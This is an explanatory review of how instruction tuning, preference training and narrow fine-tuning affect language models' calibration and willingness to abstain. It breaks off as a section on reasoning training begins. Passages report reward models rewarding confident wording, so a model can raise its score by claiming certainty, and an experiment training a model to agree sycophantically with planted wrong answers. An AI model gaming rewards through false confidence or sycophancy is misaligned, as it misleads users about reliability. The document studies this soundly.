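# Does fine-tuning a language model on narrow data destroy its willingness to say "I don't know"?

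## What does it mean for a language model to abstain, and how is it measured?

A large language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next, and an assistant is such a model after further training to answer questions. An assistant abstains when it declines to give a definite answer because it lacks the knowledge or because the question has no answer. Training an assistant further can remove this behaviour. In *SEAT*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) asked Llama3-8B-Instruct, an open assistant model from Meta, whose death Kevin Farrell had announced on 21 April 2025. The answer is Pope Francis, but the model's training data ended before that date. The model replied that it was not aware of any such announcement and asked for more context. The team also trained copies of the model on invented contracts between invented companies, which were unrelated to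 the Vatican, and asked them the same question. One copy answered that a 14-year-old boy had died, and another answered "Ringo Starr's."

Working out how much such a copy has lost takes some care, starting with which refusals to count.

### Abstention and safety refusal

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao et al., 2025), the main survey of the field, defines abstention broadly as refusal to answer a query. It considers reasons to abstain from three perspectives: the query, the model's knowledge and human values. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) illustrates each perspective with a pair of similar questions, only one of which gives the model a reason to abstain. "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous because more than one film has that title, and adding "2006" before "film" removes the ambiguity. "Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*?"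 is beyond the model's knowledge because the novel doesn't exist, while the same question about *Pride and Prejudice* is answerable. A request for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock conflicts with human values, while a request for a weekly meal plan does not.

In the survey's scheme, a system designer scores a query's answerability, the model's confidence and the fit with human values, each from 0 to 1. The system abstains fully if any score is 0 and answers if all are 1. Anything in between is partial abstention, such as when the model says it doesn't know and then guesses.

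That classification is useful, but it uses one word for two different behaviours. A model that turns down the lock-picking request may have all the information it needs but decline because a policy forbids the answer. This is usually called safety refusal. From here on, "abstention" refers only to cases like the ambiguous film and the non-existent novel.

Abstaining for lack of knowledge and refusing for safety seem to overlap inside the model without being interchangeable. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal activations of six models on 213 purpose-built sets of four closely matched prompts. The shift towards declining pointed in similar directions for both behaviours, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer of closest agreement, where 1 means identical. But a classifier trained to detect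 safety refusals sorted the knowledge cases correctly 80 to 86% of the time, while one trained on the knowledge cases sorted the safety cases correctly only 58 to 63% of the time. A change in one behaviour is therefore weak evidence about the other, which is why *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) uses separate test suites.

Treating every refusal as an admission of ignorance can be badly misleading. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tests stated confidence on multiple-choice questions, counts any reply without a readable choice from A to D as a refusal. Most of the refusals came on questions about looking up words in a text, and most of those had to do with copyright, not with whether the model knew the answer.

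As for the situations that call for abstention proper, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, sort them into six kinds:

- The answer is unknown to anyone, as with whether there is life elsewhere in the universe.
- The question rests on a false premise.
- The model's knowledge is out of date, as with the Farrell question.
- The answer depends on personal viewpoint or experience.
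- Context is missing. Their example is a dog owner who has a prescription of 5 mg per kg and asks how much to give, without mentioning the dog's weight.
- The intent is unclear, as with *Casino Royale*.

Most of these are faults in the question, and any model ought to abstain on them. But whether a model's knowledge is outdated, or is missing a fact that is on record somewhere, depends on the model. These two cases are likely to be the ones a hospital or a law firm cares about most. They are also harder to test, because the tester has to find out what the model knows before marking its answer.

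### How a model gets to its customer

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it then learns to imitate example answers. Preference training makes it more likely to give answers that people, or models used in their place, rate as better. Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check rewards correct answers, mostly in mathematics and code. For example, *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a reward of 1.0 for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and 0.2 for putting the final answer in a valid format. Under that scheme, "I don't know" earns at most 0.2, while a correct guess earns as much as a correct answer reached by sound reasoning.

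The customer then trains the finished assistant further on medical notes, contracts or in-house documents. This last step is narrow fine-tuning, and it has two main forms. Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices that are added to some of them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, which holds about 16.8 million numbers, a LoRA of rank 8 (the rank Shen and colleagues used) trains about 65,500. Even this smaller change did not preserve abstention in the earlier example, where the LoRA copy named Ringo Starr. The 14-year-old boy came from full fine-tuning.

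### Three readings of confidence

To abstain on the right questions, a model needs some signal of which answers are shaky. Researchers look for that signal in three places.

One measure of confidence is the probability the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, take the geometric mean of those probabilities so that long answers do not score low just because they are long. In a 2022 variant, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, show the model its own proposed answer and measure the probability it gives to that answer being true, which they call P(True). They also trained models to predict P(IK), for "I know", which is the probability of answering a question correctly, estimated before any specific answer is proposed.

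Evaluators can also estimate a model's confidence from how often its answers agree. They might ask the same question ten times, with some randomness in the sampling, and treat the answer as firmer if nine replies match than if four do. The last method is to prompt the model for both an answer and a probability that the answer is correct.

These readings can disagree, and even a single one depends on how the researcher takes it. Kim and Kang held each answer fixed and changed only the text before it when they read the token probabilities. Across five models and four datasets, the average token score was 0.149 when the answer followed a bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it, which also asked for a confidence. Accuracy was the same in both cases, yet the models looked underconfident in 18 of 20 settings with the bare question and overconfident in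 all 20 with the original prompt. A study that reports a change in "confidence" after fine-tuning should therefore use the same prompt before and after.

### Calibration

A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. As Guo, Pleiss and colleagues put it in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), out of 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. The usual summary of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort the $n$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, and call the set of answers in bin $m$ $B_m$. For each bin, take the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers. Then average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin:

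$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and ten at 60%, and gets six right in each bin. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 in the first bin and zero in the second. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15.

The absolute value hides the direction of the error, so an ECE of 0.15 could come from too much confidence or too little. Papers also differ in how they set the bins. Guo and colleagues make them equally wide, whereas Kadavath and colleagues put an equal number of predictions in each. This difference matters fairly little. When Kim and Kang switched between ways of estimating the error, the gap between stated and token confidence moved by only 0.005 to 0.027, whereas changing the prompt moved it by 0.287 on average.

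A deeper problem is that a model can get a perfect ECE even when its confidence doesn't help identify which answers to doubt. If the model in the example gave 60% confidence to all twenty answers, its ECE would drop to zero, because twelve are right.

### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

The AUROC, or "area under the receiver operating characteristic", detects this. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

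The original version of the twenty answers has no better AUROC than the flat one. Its 12 right answers and 8 wrong ones make 96 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 24 pairs, the wrong answer does in 24, and 48 are ties. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (24 + 48/2)/96 = 0.5, which means the model's 90% and 60% confidences don't help separate right answers from wrong ones. Halving every confidence a model gives changes its calibration but not its AUROC, because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences.

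Studies disagree on which of the three readings best ranks correct answers above wrong ones. *The First Token Knows* (2026) tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on factual questions and found stated confidence the weaker signal, with a mean AUROC of 0.700. A score from the first token of a single answer did at least as well as ten extra samples in nearly every comparison. Kim and Kang found that the best reading depended on the prompt. Token confidence averaged 0.568 after a bare question and 0.757 in the prompt that produced the answer, while stated confidence was 0.702 in both comparisons. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared agreement, stated confidence and P(True) for gpt-4.1-mini on 50 hard science questions. Agreement tracked correctness best, but stated confidence was better for deciding which answers to drop, and the sample is too small for any of the differences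 to be secure. The paper concluded that none of the three is reliable enough to be the only basis for abstaining. These models are small or older, so the numbers may not carry over to today's best models, though results will probably still depend on the method.

### Counting abstentions

Abstention, unlike confidence, is a behavior we can count. Suppose a test has 100 answerable questions and 100 unanswerable ones.

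| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 answerable questions | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| 100 unanswerable questions | – | 30 | 70 |

Abstention recall is the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstains, here 70%. Abstention precision is the share of the model's abstentions that were called for, here 70 out of 80, or 87.5%. The two can differ widely. A 14-billion-parameter model that Li and colleagues trained on mathematics, first with SFT and then with RLVR, had a precision of 92.8% but a recall of 45.2%.

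Recall is comparable across papers only when they use the same formula. The formula printed in the survey by Wen and colleagues also counts wrong answers to answerable questions in the denominator. For the table above, it gives 70/130, or 54%, while the formula used by Kirichenko and colleagues gives 70%.

A model can score 100% on recall by abstaining on every question, so the refusal rate on answerable questions, 10% in the table, is also needed. In *Stick to What You Know* (2026), the fine-tuning method with the highest recall also refused more of the questions it should have answered. The simplest single measure is the difference between the two rates, which is 70 − 10 = 60 points. It is zero for a model that always abstains and for one that never does. Unlike precision, it doesn't depend on the mix of questions if the two rates stay the same. With 900 answerable questions instead of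 100 and the same rates, precision falls from 87.5% to 44%, while the difference is still 60 points.

Strictly, over-abstention means declining a question the model would have got right. Itai and colleagues call all ten of those refusals over-abstention, but some may be refusals of answerable questions that this model cannot answer. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) checks this by asking the model the refused questions again, with instructions that rule out refusing. If it then gets three of the ten right, those three refusals were over-abstention and the other seven were justified.

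### A model that ranks well and never abstains

Suppose a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence, nine of them right, and ten at 10%, one of them right. Its ECE is zero and its AUROC is 0.90. But it answered all twenty questions, ten of them wrongly, so its abstention recall on any such set of questions is zero. Neither ECE nor AUROC measures whether the model abstains. Turning a good ranking into abstention requires a threshold, such as outputting "I don't know" whenever confidence is below 50%. With that rule, the model would withhold ten answers, nine of them wrong.

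Real models come close to this. In *ConfidenceBench*, Anthropic's models hardly ever declined a question and instead expressed uncertainty by stating lower confidence. Claude Opus 4.6 used the full range of the scale and gave clearly higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones. But the test asked for a probability, which users don't do in ordinary conversation, so they see only the answer.

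The threshold also seems easier to change than the ranking. Pan and colleagues devised a Refusal Index, the rank correlation between a model's probability of refusing a question and its probability of getting it wrong. When they used system prompts to make models more or less cautious, refusal rates varied widely, but the index shifted by only 0.07 on average (much more for Gemma-3-12B). A fine-tuned model that never abstains may therefore still have a usable ranking. If it does, adjusting the threshold would restore useful abstention, but no threshold will help if the ranking is lost.

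### Deciding what counts as an abstention

All these counts depend on recognizing abstentions correctly. The simplest method is to search replies for stock phrases, but it flags some replies that aren't abstentions and misses some that are. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) searched for words such as "can't" and "unable" and picked up replies about the song "Can't Hold Me Down". Shen and colleagues report that their phrase list missed an abstention when a model, asked for a unit price in a contract it had not seen, replied that it was not possible to calculate one without the details. Overall, phrase matching undercounted abstentions for one of their fine-tuned models, finding them on 83.5% of questions while human judges found 95.4%, and overcounted them for another, finding 21.5% while the judges found 12.7%.

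Human judges follow rubrics that differ in what they accept as abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues accept a reply that communicates uncertainty or adds caveats. The judges in Shen and colleagues' study were told to reject vague hedging and to check that the refusal engaged with the question, so a bare "I don't know" might score nothing. They didn't always follow the rubric. One reply they passed was a long explanation of how companies usually choose a shipping method, with no acknowledgment that the model didn't have the contract. Still, people can agree well when the guidelines are clear. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether AI agents refrain from acting when they should, three annotators were unanimous on 91.5% of 200 responses.

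Most large studies now use another language model to judge whether a model abstained. The judge in *AgentAbstain* differed from the human majority on 4 of the 200 cases. The one in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) matched its human annotator on 84 of 100 responses. All 4 disagreements in the first study, and 10 of the 16 in the second, were cases where the judge counted an abstention and the humans did not. Such errors are a problem when a fine-tuned model has almost stopped abstaining, because the judge will count abstentions that never happened.

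## Do instruction tuning and preference training make models overconfident?

A company that fine-tunes an assistant on its own documents starts from a model that has already gone through instruction tuning (SFT on example answers to many kinds of request) and usually preference training. Either stage might make a model overconfident. If so, a company that tested only the fine-tuned model would blame its own data for overconfidence the assistant already had.

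### The first measurements

In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues, at Anthropic, tested pretrained models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, taking the probability of each answer letter as the model's confidence. The largest models were well calibrated, even on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, but calibration depended a good deal on the format. It improved when the prompt included a few solved examples and got worse when the team replaced the last option with "none of the above", which even the largest model chose too rarely. Choosing that option is the closest a model can come to declining on such a test, so some of the tendency not to decline is present before any assistant training.

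As a side experiment, the team ran the same kind of test on a model after RLHF. Its calibration looked very poor, but a simple correction largely fixed it. The correction uses a temperature $T$, which rescales the probabilities $p_i$ of the options:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution without changing the order of the options, so the model still picks the same answer. At $T = 2.5$, the value Kadavath and colleagues used, a model that gives 97% to one option and 1% to each of three others would instead give about 68% to the first and just under 11% to each of the others. One temperature worked for three different evaluations, which suggests that RLHF had mostly exaggerated the model's existing preferences by a similar amount in each. Kadavath and colleagues attributed the exaggeration to reinforcement learning pushing predictions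 towards whatever earns the most reward, and warned that more intensive training might distort calibration in ways no temperature could correct.

A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) included a similar comparison on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic and professional subjects. The pretrained GPT-4 was "highly calibrated", and post-training hurt its calibration significantly. Forgotten knowledge is an unlikely cause, because the two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of other professional and academic exams. OpenAI compared the model only before and after all of post-training, so we can't tell from this result which part did the harm.

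Later studies have found similar damage and similarly easy repairs. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports an ECE of 25.2% on medical exam questions for a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained with SFT and DPO, a form of preference training that learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers. Using a pretrained model as the reference for recalibration cut this to 5.4%. The same method cut GPT-4o's ECE from 21.2% to 7.0%, even though the reference was a much smaller open model. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that predicts a separate temperature for each token, because RLHF shifts calibration by varying amounts. It improved on earlier corrections by 10 to 50%.

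None of these corrections makes a model abstain, since they come without a threshold and the user still gets the preferred answer.

### Why pretraining should produce calibration at all

Pretrained models are calibrated, which is a little surprising because nobody trains them to be. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that also predicts which later training should harm calibration.

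To measure confidence, they sample several answers to each question and group them by meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. The model's confidence is the share of samples in the largest group, and its answer counts as correct if that group matches the correct answer.

Now suppose that on some set of questions the model is 70% confident but right only 60% of the time. An obvious improvement would be to make every wording of the favorite answer a little less likely whenever confidence is 70%, until those wordings add up to 60%. For a question $x$ and a possible reply $z$, Nakkiran and colleagues write corrections of this kind as

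$$\tilde p(z \mid x) \propto \begin{cases} p(z \mid x)\, e^{\tau(c)} & \text{if } z \text{ gives the favorite answer} \\ p(z \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $c$ is the model's confidence on that question and $\tau$ is any rule that turns a confidence into a number between −1 and 1.

Pretraining minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of $-\log p$ for the text that appears. In the example, the correction raises the loss by $\ln(0.7/0.6) \approx 0.154$ on the 60% of questions where the favorite is right and lowers it by $\ln(0.4/0.3) \approx 0.288$ on the other 40%, a net reduction of about 0.023 per question. More generally, for questions at confidence $c$, the slope of the loss at $\tau = 0$ is $c$ minus the accuracy, so some correction lowers the loss unless the two are equal. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no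 correction of this form can lower its loss.

The argument then assumes that pretraining probably finds the easy improvements, even though it doesn't find the best possible model. If a correction is simple to learn and would reduce the loss, the model should have learned it already.

The correction is simple when a model can predict what it will say, even if it can't produce the right answer. A model writes one token at a time, so to make a "Paris" answer less likely it has to adjust its first token, before the wording is settled. For this it needs an internal estimate of how likely it is to end up answering Paris. The team proves that if such estimates are available throughout the answer, a small addition to the network can make the correction. Calibration should therefore appear where a model can predict its own distribution of answers from the question alone.

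Only the equivalence between calibration and the absence of a useful correction has a full proof. The other steps in the argument rest on proofs of weaker statements and on experiments.

SFT also uses cross-entropy, so the theory gives no reason to expect it to ruin calibration, at least on questions like those in its training data. Preference training is different. Suppose that for some type of question, one answer is right 60% of the time and another 40%. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives the answers in those proportions, but a reward for being right is highest when it always gives the first. Its samples then agree completely, so its confidence is 100% and its accuracy is 60%. Developers usually penalize a model for moving too far from its starting point, which limits this effect but doesn't remove the incentive. The theory doesn't imply that RLVR preserves calibration either.

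### Testing the theory

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models from several families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of trivia and factual questions and two sets of mathematics questions. For each question, they sampled 50 answers, asking the model for a single word or phrase, a full sentence, or written reasoning followed by an answer.

Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including models of a billion parameters or fewer. In the multiple-choice results of Kadavath and colleagues, by contrast, larger models were better calibrated. Many of the assistant versions were miscalibrated, typically by being overconfident.

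Comparing a pretrained model with a released assistant still mixes the effects of several training stages. The team therefore compared Mistral-7B with two models derived from it, one after SFT and one after both SFT and DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This is fairly direct evidence that preference training can harm calibration, although it comes from only one lineage.

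Written reasoning also worsened calibration, as the theory predicts, because a model often can't predict its final answer before working through the problem. But here pretrained models became underconfident. On grade-school mathematics, their most common answer was almost always right, yet many individual samples disagreed with it. Assistants that reasoned first were also underconfident on those problems and overconfident on harder, competition-style ones. So post-training doesn't always make models overconfident, even by this one measure of confidence.

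The researchers also checked the mechanism by training small LoRA additions on pretrained Qwen2.5 models to predict, directly from the question, the distribution of answers the model would give. Calibration was better in the settings where this was easy to learn.

### The case against instruction tuning

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about which training stage harms calibration. They started from the pretrained LLaMA-7B, did the training themselves, and measured ECE throughout. They tested the model on predicting the next token of ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and answering MMLU questions, using token probability as the measure of confidence each time.

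Instruction tuning generally made calibration worse. Full fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions and answers generated with an OpenAI model, did the most harm. Conversations written by volunteers for the OpenAssistant project did less, even with equal amounts of data. On MMLU, the model trained on the volunteers' data was better calibrated than the original after one pass through the data, but its calibration worsened over the next two. Zhu and colleagues suspect that Alpaca did more harm because it is less diverse, since it was generated from only 175 seed tasks and its answers are more similar in meaning. They did not test the effect of diversity separately.

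LoRA harmed calibration less than full fine-tuning did on all three tests. With full fine-tuning, calibration became visibly worse with each further pass, while with LoRA it often changed by around 0.001.

RLHF, by contrast, added no significant harm over three passes, but this result may understate its effect. The team started RLHF from the model already trained for three passes on Alpaca, the treatment that did the most damage, so the model had less good calibration left to lose. They also used LoRA for the RLHF stage to save computation, and their own results suggest that LoRA limits this kind of harm. A fair comparison would have used the same training method for both stages.

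SFT may have done much more damage here than in the Mistral lineage because Zhu and colleagues' training broke the conditions of the theory, although the two studies also measure confidence differently. Cross-entropy protects calibration only on data like the training data, and only while no easy correction to the model's predictions would lower its loss on new text. Repeated passes over a small, uniform dataset can lower the loss on that dataset while raising it on other text. Nakkiran and colleagues give much the same explanation for overconfident image classifiers, which developers often keep training after the loss on test images has started to rise. The steady worsening from pass to pass fits this explanation. It would also mean that how long and how narrowly a model is trained matters more than the choice between SFT and preference training, so many passes over a few thousand in-house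 documents could make a model overconfident with either method.

However, fine-tuning doesn't always worsen calibration. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) compared image-and-text models before and after fine-tuning. Accuracy and average confidence both rose, and calibration improved on more datasets than it worsened on.

### Preference collapse, and a repair by fine-tuning

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) also blames preference training, and attributes the overconfidence to preference collapse. If people prefer one answer to another 70% of the time, a model that learned this preference faithfully would favor the first answer by 70 to 30. RLHF and DPO tend to push the ratio well past that, towards always giving the first answer. Xiao and colleagues argue that this effect carries over to multiple-choice exam questions, where the model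 concentrates its probability on one of the four letters whether or not that letter is right.

They call the problem universal, but they tested their repair on four models chosen partly because their calibration was poor. The official Llama-3.1-8B was decently calibrated, so they used a different assistant built on Llama 3.1. Overconfidence after preference training is evidently common, but a developer can avoid or correct it.

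The repair is itself a form of narrow fine-tuning. Xiao and colleagues took 3,000 multiple-choice questions from general, medical and elementary science sets and used LoRA with ordinary cross-entropy to train each model to output the correct letter. On new questions from the same sets, ECE fell from 14.2–20.1% to 2.4–6.5%, and accuracy rose slightly. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory would predict the drop in ECE, since the training used cross-entropy on questions just like the test questions.

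On a science test from outside the training sets, the advantage was less clear. The fine-tuned models had a lower ECE than the originals, but a single temperature did as well or better for two of the four:

| Model | Original ECE | With a temperature | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu | 12.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% |
| Vicuna-7B | 8.5% | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| Olmo2-7B | 13.3% | 11.6% | 2.3% |
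| Mistral-7B | 13.2% | 9.9% | 4.2% |

Xiao and colleagues also ask when calibration can be fully restored. They define a threshold as the highest accuracy a model could reach with an ECE of zero. Below the threshold, a model can be perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy, while above it some calibration error is unavoidable by definition. They leave open how to find the threshold for a real model, so developers can't yet use the theory to decide when to stop.

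The experiments do show a trade-off between accuracy and calibration. When the Llama model was also trained to predict the text of the questions, its accuracy on the training sets' subjects rose from 62% to 83%. However, its ECE was 9.0%, compared with 2.4% for the gentler training, even with an extra term in the loss to limit calibration error. Without that term, accuracy reached 90% and calibration was poor. On the outside science test, accuracy was 80% with either the gentler or the harder training. A company that judged its model only by accuracy on in-house questions would choose the worse-calibrated version.

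Every multiple-choice question, in both training and testing, came with an instruction to answer with a single letter. The repaired models give better probabilities on such questions, but the format did not allow "I don't know", and the models trained on 3,000 examples in which the response was always one of the options.

### Confidence in words

Most users never see a model's token probabilities. They see a reply that sounds sure or unsure, or a stated percentage if they ask for one. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared stated confidence with token probabilities in ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, all trained with RLHF. On trivia, science and TruthfulQA questions, the stated figure was typically better calibrated, often cutting expected calibration error (ECE) by about half.

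Tian and colleagues compared two measures of confidence in the same finished models, so RLHF could have made stated confidence worse even though it was the better of the two. Stated confidence can also have a lower ECE without being better at picking out wrong answers, as the AUROC results for smaller models showed.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared models' confidence ratings before and after preference training, using a scale from 0 to 10 on common-sense questions. The ratings were spread fairly widely after SFT alone, but clustered towards the top of the scale after preference training with either DPO or PPO (a standard reinforcement learning method for RLHF).

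The researchers traced this to the reward model, a separate model trained on human preferences to score answers during RLHF. They gave reward models two copies of the same answer, one ending with a confidence score of 7 to 10 and the other with 0 to 3. The reward models consistently scored the confident copy higher, both for good answers and for answers that people had rejected. A model trained with such a reward model can therefore raise its score just by claiming to be sure.

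*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found a related bias in a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. It gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Since emphatic statements scored below plain ones, the bias was mainly a penalty for hedging. That is more worrying for abstention than a reward for emphasis would be, because an honest admission of doubt will often look like a hedge. People in the same study relied on hedged statements only about 10% of the time, compared with 86% for plain ones. Models still favored confident phrases over hedged ones at the maximum sampling temperature, so the correction that worked on token probabilities doesn't fix the wording.

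Leng and colleagues tried two ways to remove the bias. The first retrains the reward model on copies of answers with confidence scores attached, so that it learns to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. The second leaves the reward model alone and adjusts the reward during training:

$$r = \hat r + w\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the reward for the answer with its confidence score removed, $\bar r$ is a running average of recent rewards, $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and $w$ is set to 2. A model that states 90% confidence gains an extra 0.8 if its answer scores one point above the average and loses 0.8 if it scores one point below. At 50% confidence, the reward doesn't change. The method needs no answer key, but it treats a high reward as a sign of a correct answer, so it inherits any other mistakes the reward model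 makes.

Both fixes reduced ECE in most tests and kept performance in open conversation close to that of ordinary RLHF. Leng and colleagues also extended the first fix to DPO, where it again lowered ECE without reducing accuracy.

They write that ordinary PPO made calibration worse than SFT, but their results for Llama3-8B show a lower ECE after PPO in 9 of 12 comparisons. For Mistral-7B answering directly, ECE rose on five of six datasets, but by less than 0.02 each time. Accuracy helps explain the Llama result. On grade-school mathematics with written reasoning, PPO raised accuracy from 55% to 74%, while ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26. If all of the error was overconfidence, average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, so it rose slightly, from 98.5% to 99.6%, and calibration improved only because the model got more of the problems right.

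A fix can also improve calibration without making stated confidence much more useful for deciding when to abstain. On common-sense questions answered directly, the adjusted reward cut Llama's ECE from 0.173 to 0.046, but AUROC hardly moved, from 0.582 to 0.584. The model had learned to state lower confidence overall, but it was still barely better than chance at giving its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. If it abstained whenever its stated confidence fell below a threshold, it would choose poorly which questions to decline.

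### Do the studies disagree because they measure different things?

Instruction tuning and preference training do make models overconfident to some extent, but the same training affects token probabilities, agreement between samples and stated confidence differently. Adjusting the temperature can calibrate token probabilities, but it does little to change how confidently a model words its answers. Preference training has been found to inflate stated confidence, but stated confidence can still be better calibrated than token probabilities, as has also been found.

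But this can't explain the sharpest disagreement. Zhu and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues both used the probabilities of answer letters on MMLU questions, yet they blame different stages. The models they studied were trained differently. Zhu and colleagues added a light round of RLHF to a model whose calibration SFT had already spoiled. Xiao and colleagues studied released models that had gone through their developers' full preference training, and picked ones with a visible problem. The findings can both be true, because preference training can ruin good calibration but a light round may do little to a model that has already lost it.

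A recent experiment fits that pattern. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) tried to damage Qwen3-8B's calibration by training it to agree with users even when they are wrong. The model earned a point for agreeing with a planted wrong answer and lost one for contradicting it, with up to half a point more for using confident language. After 750 training steps, its ECE on 1,000 MMLU questions had risen from 0.097 to 0.103, a change well within chance (p = 0.38).

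Calibration did not collapse, despite the paper's title. Sahoo suggests that the model resisted the training, because it had corrected the planted error in two of three sampled prompts before training began. The result may also depend on the starting model, which had probably been through post-training already. The paper describes it as "raw pretrained weights" but attributes its resistance to instruction tuning. The reward also applied to free-text replies, while the test measured only the probabilities of four letters, so the model could have learned to sound more certain without changing those probabilities.

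The experiment's control condition is closer to what a company might do. Sahoo fine-tuned another copy of Qwen3-8B with LoRA for one pass over 3,000 trivia questions with correct answers. Its ECE was 0.099, almost the same as the original's, so at least by this measure, this short, light fine-tuning did little to the model's calibration. Its accuracy fell from 55.6% to 53.9%.

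## Which stages of training add abstention, and which remove it?

A well-calibrated model doesn't necessarily abstain, so to learn how training affects abstention, researchers have to count abstentions at each stage. They can do this with AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko and colleagues assembled from 20 datasets. It has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions covering the six situations listed earlier, plus answerable questions for comparison.

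They made some of the unanswerable questions by deleting information. They took problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, that state facts before asking a question, and removed everything except the question. They did the same with graduate-level science questions and the mathematics part of MMLU. They also removed the patient's details from MediQ, a medical dataset. A model that gives a definite answer to one of these questions has guessed or made up the missing facts.

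A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each reply was an abstention. It agreed with human labels 88% of the time, about as often as two larger judges did. Its prompt also included the label for whether the question called for abstention. This could have biased it towards the expected verdict in doubtful cases, so small differences between models may be unreliable.

Most of the ordinary assistants abstained on 60 to 70% of the questions that called for it. Model size made almost no difference. Llama 3.1 scored 66% with 8 billion parameters, 64% with 70 billion and 68% with 405 billion. Results varied far more between datasets, from nearly perfect on a set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on MediQ.

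### General post-training adds abstention

The Allen Institute for AI built the Tülu 3 family of open models on Llama 3.1. It released a copy of the models after each stage of training, so Kirichenko and colleagues could test the same models after SFT, DPO and RLVR. The table gives averages over all the datasets. The last row shows Meta's assistants, which start from the same pretrained models.

| | Recall, 8B | Accuracy, 8B | Recall, 70B | Accuracy, 70B |
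|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained Llama 3.1 | 44% | 42% | 49% | 50% |
| Tülu after SFT | 43% | 65% | 57% | 70% |
| Tülu after DPO | 53% | 74% | 67% | 79% |
| Tülu after RLVR | 51% | 75% | 66% | 79% |
| Meta's assistant | 66% | 70% | 64% | 74% |

SFT and DPO together added 9 points of recall to the smaller model and 18 to the larger one. Meta's training added 22 and 15 points, respectively. So a good part of an assistant's abstention comes from general post-training, which can also make it overconfident. A company that fine-tunes such an assistant could lose these gains.

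SFT raised recall in most of the six situations but lowered it sharply where context was missing. More datasets cover missing context than any other situation, which helps explain why the smaller model's average did not rise after SFT. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the SFT data contained too few prompts of this kind, but did not test this.

Some of Tülu's gain may come from overlap between its training data and the test. The training data include part of CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model shouldn't simply comply with, and several parts of AbstentionBench come from the same collection. The smaller model also began to abstain too often on questions about recent events. Still, the gains in Meta's assistants suggest that the improvement isn't specific to Tülu's data.

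RLVR then lowered the score by 2 points at the smaller size and 1 at the larger. Tülu's RLVR stage used mathematics and instructions that a program can check the model has followed. Drops this small would mean little by themselves, given the judge's error rate, but models with heavier training in reasoning lost much more.

### Reasoning training as narrow fine-tuning

A reasoning model writes out its working, often at length, before it answers, and developers usually train this ability on mathematics and code. Training a finished assistant this way is narrow fine-tuning, because the model gets a lot of practice at one kind of problem, which always has an answer.

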